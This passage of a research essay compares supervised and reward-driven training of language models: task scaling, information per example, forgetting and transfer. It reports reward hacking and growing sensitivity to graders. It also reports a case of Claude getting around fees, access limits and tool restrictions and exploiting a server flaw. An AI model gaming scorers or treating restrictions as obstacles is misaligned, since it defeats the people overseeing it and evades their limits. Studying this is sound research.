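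The comparison is limited because CoinRun's agents had no earlier training that might have favoured one goal over another, while a language model starts with strong habits of following instructions. Some of the flagged environments were also just broken and would have taught a model nothing. Still, Anthropic has found that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. It also reports that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce reward seeking.

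Researchers who only increased the number of tasks might see no change in what a model pursues, because the new tasks would never distinguish between the candidate goals. They would need to vary both the number of tasks and the share with flawed scorers, for example by training on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with flawed scorers in 0%, 2% and 10% of them at each size. If only the share of flawed scorers mattered, more tasks would not in themselves encourage a model to pursue scores. If a fixed 2% had a greater effect in larger collections, that would support the argument from variety.

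### Measuring sensitivity to the score

Rates of reward hacking are an imperfect measure of what a model pursues, because a model can apply a memorized trick without regard to the scorer, and one that pursues the score may behave well as long as good behaviour earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by changing what a model believes about its graders.

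They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as academic papers and news articles. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = r₁ − r₂,

where r₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and r₂ is how often the second does. If the first copy writes them in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. Setting the grader against another authority makes it less likely that the documents simply brought one style to mind.

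Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reward training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. A late version's honesty also depended far more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty than an early version's did. Reward can evidently come to shape a model's choices in its own right, which counts against a strong reading of Turner's thesis. But the team compared points in a single run, so the cause could be longer practice on the same tasks, and the result doesn't directly show whether task variety matters.

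They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. For the one based on GPT-OSS-120b, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points. Yudelson and Ivanov also started from GPT-OSS-120b, but their model made little effort to discover what unfamiliar scorers would reward. The two findings are compatible because the invented documents state what the grader rewards, so the model doesn't have to find out. Sensitivity to a known score may develop well before any persistent search for ways to raise an unknown one. A study that measured only one could easily misjudge how far general steering had developed.

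### Ways around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real behaviour like the example of the stopped database. In some cases, Claude worked around a fee or an access requirement to get the data. In others, it got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, exploited a software flaw on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic found minimal impact outside its tests and considers these cases significantly less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

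An agent capable of general steering would find another route when the first one closed. But a route can close because of a breakdown or because of a restriction, and the people responsible for a restriction want the agent to respect it. An agent that pursued everything its instructions implied would restart a stopped database but would stop if access required a fee. One that pursued only the requested data would look for a way around both.

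Some of these cases could also have a narrower explanation. Pretraining or a few programming environments can teach a model the standard fixes that software engineers use when a page won't load. A model that applied one of these fixes to a page someone had deliberately closed off would be misapplying a task-specific heuristic, much like the reliance on listed actions that BabyAI may have taught. Anthropic's account does not compare models trained on different numbers of tasks, so it is better evidence that deployed models sometimes treat restrictions as obstacles than that training on many tasks makes them do so.

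## Where supervised and reward-driven training differ across these cases

Researchers have measured how success grows with the number of tasks and what agents pursue, but almost never both in the same experiment. The table compares the main cases. The first five studies used supervision and the rest used reward.

| Study | Unit counted | Range | Held out for testing | Shape of the curve | Test of aims |
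|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, FLAN | Datasets | 11–39 | Three clusters of tasks | Rises at every step but one | None |
| Sanh and colleagues, T0 | Datasets | 39–55 | Natural language inference | Falls, then rises | None |
| Wang and colleagues, Super-NaturalInstructions | Tasks with a written definition | Up to 757 | 12 types of task | Log-linear | None |
| Google Research, Flan Collection | Tasks from several collections | 8 to over 1,800 | MMLU | Log-linear | None |
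| Raventós and colleagues, regression | Hidden vectors | Up to 2¹⁵ and beyond | New vectors from the same distribution | Smooth, with a threshold for the effect of more data | None |
| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | Levels of one game | 100–16,000, and unlimited | New levels of the same game | Near log-linear, then a ceiling | Yes, in later work that moved the coin |
| Bauer and colleagues, XLand | Tasks in the pool | 200 million and 25 billion | New worlds and games | Two points, with the larger pool ahead | Indirect, through one task with the usual method blocked |
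| Li and colleagues, InternBootcamp | Kinds of puzzle | 8–512 | Possibly nothing | Steady rise | None |
| Zeng and colleagues, RLVE | Kinds of puzzle | 1–256 | 50 kinds of puzzle | Rises at every step | None |
| *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* | Environments | 1 or 2 | The other environments | Almost flat | None |
| He, Chen and colleagues, agents | Environments, tasks and attempts | Up to 8 repositories in software repair | Unseen environments | Gains shrink with each doubling | None |
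| Qi and colleagues, flawed scorers | Environments | 80 | Unfamiliar tests | One size only | Yes |

The most regular curve under reward comes from CoinRun, where the test levels differed least from the training levels. The direct tests of aims didn't produce a curve, because Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was out of place, and Qi and colleagues trained on a single collection. None of these teams compared the slopes directly by training one model with both methods on several sizes of the same collection. For now, any argument for expecting similar slopes has to be based on how the two kinds of training work.

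### Where the right answers come from

Supervision supplies the right answer, while reward can only strengthen attempts the model already makes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) shows this limit in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GeneralPoints, a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Every run that used reward without supervised training first failed, because the model's long, rambling answers contained nothing the scorer could use. Reward also failed to correct a model that had received too much supervised training. That model kept applying the rule it had learned, even when the prompt stated a different one.

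This weakens the analogy for skill, mainly for tasks near the limit of the model's ability. But practice on other tasks can raise that limit, as training on InternBootcamp's mixture seems to have done.

### How much each example can teach

One way to measure the information in a supplied answer is by how much it surprises the model, which in bits is

−log₂ π(y*|x).

If an answer has fifty tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the answer carries 50 bits. A pass-or-fail score on an attempt that succeeds with probability p carries on average

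H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt when the probability of success is 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. Eight attempts at a problem can therefore provide at most 8 bits, however long the answers are.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information reward provides over a whole training run, counting at most one bit per attempt. About 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each provide at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reward-trained predecessor of R1, provided at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines tested the reasoning with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Under reward, even the smallest version, which added 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, worked as well as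 training every parameter.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics by adjusting only 13 parameters. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% under reward and to 83% under supervision. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Part of this gain may come from answer format, because another evaluation quoted in the paper puts the model at 88.2% before this training. But averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters with reward achieved 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

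Morris and colleagues suggest that reward provides less information than supervision, but less of it is irrelevant. Over many attempts, whatever helps earn the reward recurs among the successes, while everything else averages out. In supervised training, the supplied answer doesn't indicate which parts matter, so the model also has to learn its wording and other incidental details.

Supervision and reward differ less on many of the tasks in early instruction tuning. Once a model knows that it must label a film review "positive" or "negative", the correct label carries about one bit on average, no more than a pass-or-fail score. The difference is large when the supplied answer is a worked solution or a long text.

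Spread over 512 tasks, 320,000 bits come to only 625 per task, about as many as a dozen of the fifty-token answers above provide. That is too little to teach a model much new content for each task, which weakens the analogy for skill where the tasks need knowledge the model lacks. But it doesn't settle whether the model learns general methods or task-specific heuristics. If pretraining has already given the model a thousand possible habits, ten bits are enough to pick one, so reward could select a different habit for each task with far fewer than 625 bits.

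The amount of training signal can also change while the source of the answers stays the same. *SRPO* (2026) describes training in which the model makes its own attempts but receives a score for each token, based on how it compares with a teacher's predictions. Longer attempts therefore provide more signal, and *SRPO* reports that such methods need 10 to 100 times fewer training steps than methods that give a reward only at the end.

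### How many of the tasks actually teach

Under DeepSeek's algorithm and others like it, a problem teaches nothing if every attempt gets the same score. With eight independent attempts, each successful with probability p, the chance that the scores differ is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

At p = 0.5 this is about 0.99, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.08. Suppose a developer has 512 kinds of puzzle, and the model finds most of them far too easy or far too hard. The developer draws one problem of each kind:

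| Success rate per attempt | Chance that eight attempts differ | Kinds of puzzle | Problems that teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 206 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 206 | 16 |
| Total | | 512 | 131 |

Only 131 of the 512 problems produce any learning, and three quarters of them come from the same 100 kinds of puzzle. If training raises the success rate on these 100 kinds to 99% and changes nothing else, only about 40 problems produce learning. RLVE and InternBootcamp replace the problems that produce none, which keeps up the amount of training but leaves the mixture just as narrow.

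Success rates can vary widely between problems in a real training run. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 138,000 attempts at mathematics problems, eight per problem. The model solved only about 10,000 of the roughly 17,000 problems even once, leaving about 40% unsolved. About 28% of all attempts succeeded, which would have left only 7% of the problems unsolved if all had been equally difficult. These were single problems in one field, but whole tasks can drop out of training in the same way.

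Under reward, a model learns little from tasks that are too easy or too hard for it. Supervised training doesn't filter tasks this way. The number of tasks used in reward training therefore overstates the variety the model learned from, and if performance stays flat as tasks are added, the reason may only be that the new tasks were too easy or too hard. This weakens comparisons between reward and supervision more than it weakens the case that variety helps.

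Developers can also do a good deal to ensure that attempts at the same problem earn different scores. Zeng and colleagues monitor the share of problems with mixed scores, which they call the "effective prompt ratio", and found that it stayed highest when they adjusted the difficulty. Their system moves to harder problems once the success rate reaches 90%, a rate at which eight attempts would still give mixed scores 57% of the time. WebShop and BabyAI award partial credit, so two failed attempts can earn different scores and the agent can still learn from them.

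### When tasks pull against one another

A gradient is the direction in which changing a model's parameters improves a task's score fastest. When a model trains on several tasks together, it follows the sum of their gradients. A task with a larger gradient can dominate this sum, and gradients that point in opposing directions can partly cancel.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, drew the same number of problems from each task and still found large differences in gradient size. Squared gradients were up to 15 times as large for programming as for one set of mathematics problems, and up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for harder mathematics. The square root of 33 is about 5.7, so arithmetic influenced the model as though its learning rate were up to 5.7 times that of harder mathematics. Yet arithmetic improved least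 of all the tasks in the second half of training. Training more on tasks with large gradients lowered the average test score in five of six comparisons.

Unequal reward scales, such as one environment scoring answers out of 1 and another out of 100, do not explain the imbalance, because these experiments used DeepSeek's algorithm, which cancels such differences by dividing by the standard deviation. (An algorithm that only subtracts the average, like the one Thinking Machines used, would not cancel them.) Wu and colleagues also found no explanation in success rates or answer length. The imbalance is a hazard of training on many rewarded tasks, but it may not be a difference between reward and supervision, because they did not test supervised training.

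Another problem is that a learned judge's scores may not be comparable across prompts. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) have the judge set out criteria for each prompt before it scores any answers. They also weaken the parts of an update that oppose what the model learned in earlier stages and strengthen the parts that agree with it.

#### Opposing directions

For two gradients g and h, the usual measure of agreement is their cosine similarity,

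(g · h) / (|g| |h|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A common remedy for a negative value, called gradient surgery, removes from one gradient the part that opposes the other. If g = (2, 1) and h = (−1, 1), then g · h = −1. Surgery replaces g with (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to h, so following it no longer harms the other task to a first approximation. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies this separately to each part of the network, because in reward training on several fields some parts show strong conflict and others very little.

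Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four fields, either mixed together or one after another:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervision, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervision, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
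| Reward, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reward, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Training in stages hurt the supervised model but worked well for the one trained with reward. Most of the supervised model's average relative loss of 23.1% came from its collapse in logic, and it improved in all four fields when its tasks were mixed. Instruction tuning on large collections normally mixes tasks, so this kind of conflict doesn't much threaten the results of FLAN and its successors.

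Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method changes the parameters. Under reward, the changes for different fields had a similarity of around 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more under supervision. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so the rewarded changes were about as unrelated as random ones. That would explain why they do little harm to one another. It cannot explain transfer, because to a first approximation a change at right angles to another task's gradient doesn't help that task. Yet the analogy for skill depends on transfer, and rewarding one field did raise scores in the others, by 2.3 points on average. The useful overlap must be in something that a single similarity figure for the whole network doesn't capture.

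Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found that tasks can share neurons under reward training, and that this overlap can do harm as well as good. They used reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score rose from 59.6 to 66.5 during the mathematics stage, then fell to 57.7 by the end of the later stages, lower than before the mathematics training. The gradients for mathematics and question answering had near-zero similarity throughout, but the two tasks use many of the same neurons, and in some layers training moved those neurons in opposite directions. Programming and mathematics helped each other, and training mostly moved their shared neurons in the same direction. A short return to mathematics training brought the score back to 66.0 with little loss on the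 other tasks.

Serious interference between tasks can therefore occur in reward training too. Another example is *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, where updates from different visual environments opposed one another. This is a reason to check how adding tasks affects each old one, whichever training method is used.

### Why reward training tends to forget less

Reward-driven training usually preserves earlier abilities better than supervised training does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with each method on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reward kept much more of their earlier abilities.

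Their explanation is that reward training settles on a successful behaviour close to the model's original one. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for original probabilities p and new probabilities q is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log₂(q(y)/p(y)).

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 60% of the time, and two right answers, B and C, 30% and 10% of the time. Reward raises B and C in proportion, to 75% and 25%, and D is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits. If the supervised data happens to contain only C, the model has to move to 100% C, and D is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reward training finds the fully successful behaviour with the smallest D. They also found that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. (The best predictor was the divergence in the opposite direction, D(p‖q), which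 explained 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.)

Further experiments traced the advantage to the source of the answers. A model that trained only on its own correct answers, which is supervised training in form, forgot about as little as one trained with full reward. A model that trained on outside answers forgot much more, even when it also learned to avoid wrong ones. The image classifier forgot even less after supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence than after reward training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds, in a simple mathematical model, that supervision can cause less forgetting than reward if the original behaviour is concentrated around a single kind of answer, but that reward does better when there are several kinds.

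This difference favours reward for adding tasks, because the model forgets less of what it already knew with each new one. But it forgets less because reward training keeps it close to what it already does, which is also why so much reward training looks like it draws out existing abilities rather than teaching new ones.

### Does reward also transfer better?

Chu and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that it does. In GeneralPoints, they trained models with all face cards counting as 10 and tested them with jacks, queens and kings worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. Both methods started from the same model and used the same computation:

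| Test under the changed rule | Start | After reward | After supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The losses from supervised training are much larger than most of the gains from reward training, and those gains depend partly on the training setup. During reward training, the model could revise an answer after a checking program responded to it. Its score on the text version of the card game under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten such checks, but by only 0.5 with one.

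Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute supervised training's weaker generalization to prompts that never changed. A model that always sees the same rule can do well in training without using it. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and told them at test time to answer with numbers instead of words such as "up" and "down". The models kept using the old words, and their moves were still mostly right under the old rule. When every training example assigned four random words to the four directions, the models learned to follow new instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped them with larger puzzles, and with both changes supervised training matched or beat reward-driven training.

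This result supports the first premise of the argument by analogy, because varied instructions stopped supervised models from memorizing. It also shows a limit of the original comparison, since Chu and colleagues measured how well training on one rule transfers to another, while the analogy is about how transfer grows with the number of rules. Reward-driven training could transfer better than supervised training with one rule but gain less from each additional rule.

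Hou and colleagues matched the amount of data instead. In most comparisons, supervised models see one correct answer per problem, while reward-trained models learn from eight attempts. Reward training on mathematics raised the average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervision on one answer per problem did worse, but supervision on as many attempts as reward training used, including wrong ones, did about as well. Supervision on a mix of 90% answers from the reward-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still. The larger sets contained more of the rarer solution methods, which Hou and colleagues credit with much of the improvement. If they are right, more varied methods can help even when the problems stay the same.

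This evidence weakens the case for reward less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the supervised training data came largely from reward-trained models. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model already trained with reward on the same puzzles, and most of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from a reward-trained model. Second, some of the original gap may be superficial. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing would score about 10%, one of the supervised models scored 1.1%, so it must often have failed to give its answer in a form that could be scored.

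A supervised model may also need more training than researchers usually give it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little in other fields and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in science. Training on worked solutions to a single arithmetic game gave 43.8% in programming and 53.0% in science, slightly better than training on varied mathematics problems without the reasoning. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but learned little from them. Training on the mathematics solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after generating reasoning that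 justified doing so.

These studies give no good reason to expect either method to be inherently better at transferring skill. The quality and variety of the answers matter at least as much as whether they are examples or scored attempts.

### An instruction to follow and a scorer to satisfy

In instruction tuning, every task comes with a description, and the supplied answer shows how to follow it. When Wei and colleagues removed the descriptions, the benefit for new tasks disappeared. Rewarded tasks usually have a description too, but they also have a scorer, and an attempt can score well without following the description. An instruction-tuning dataset may contain wrong answers, which the model will learn to copy, but the training doesn't reward the model for finding new ways to be marked correct.

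This difference has little effect on the conclusion about skills, because practice with a scorer can teach skills that carry over as long as most high-scoring attempts really do the task. It does matter for the conclusion about steering, because evidence from instruction tuning, however strong, can't show whether training on more rewarded tasks would teach a model to follow task descriptions or to satisfy scorers.

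The proof by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests what to expect if training moves a model to the closest behaviour that always passes. Suppose the model passes a programming task honestly in 30% of attempts and by a trick in 1%. Training would preserve this 30 to 1 ratio, so the model would then use the trick in about 3% of attempts. A thousand tasks like this would leave it almost as honest as before. But if the tests are broken and no honest program can pass, the closest successful behaviour is to use the trick every time.

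Broken and sound tasks affect each other because one network learns both. The proof assumes the model can settle on the closest successful behaviour, but a real network may carry a trick from broken tasks into sound ones, as the model trained by Qi and colleagues did. The calculation also starts from what the model already tries, so a more capable model, which can find more tricks, could behave quite differently after training on the same tasks.

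Reward training also gives a model practice in recovering from mistakes, which makes general steering more likely than the comparison with instruction tuning would suggest. The answers supplied in supervised training usually show a task going well, but under reward the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those in which it notices a mistake and recovers. The benefit of extra checks in the card game is consistent with this, although that experiment measured success under a changed rule and did not block the usual route to a result.
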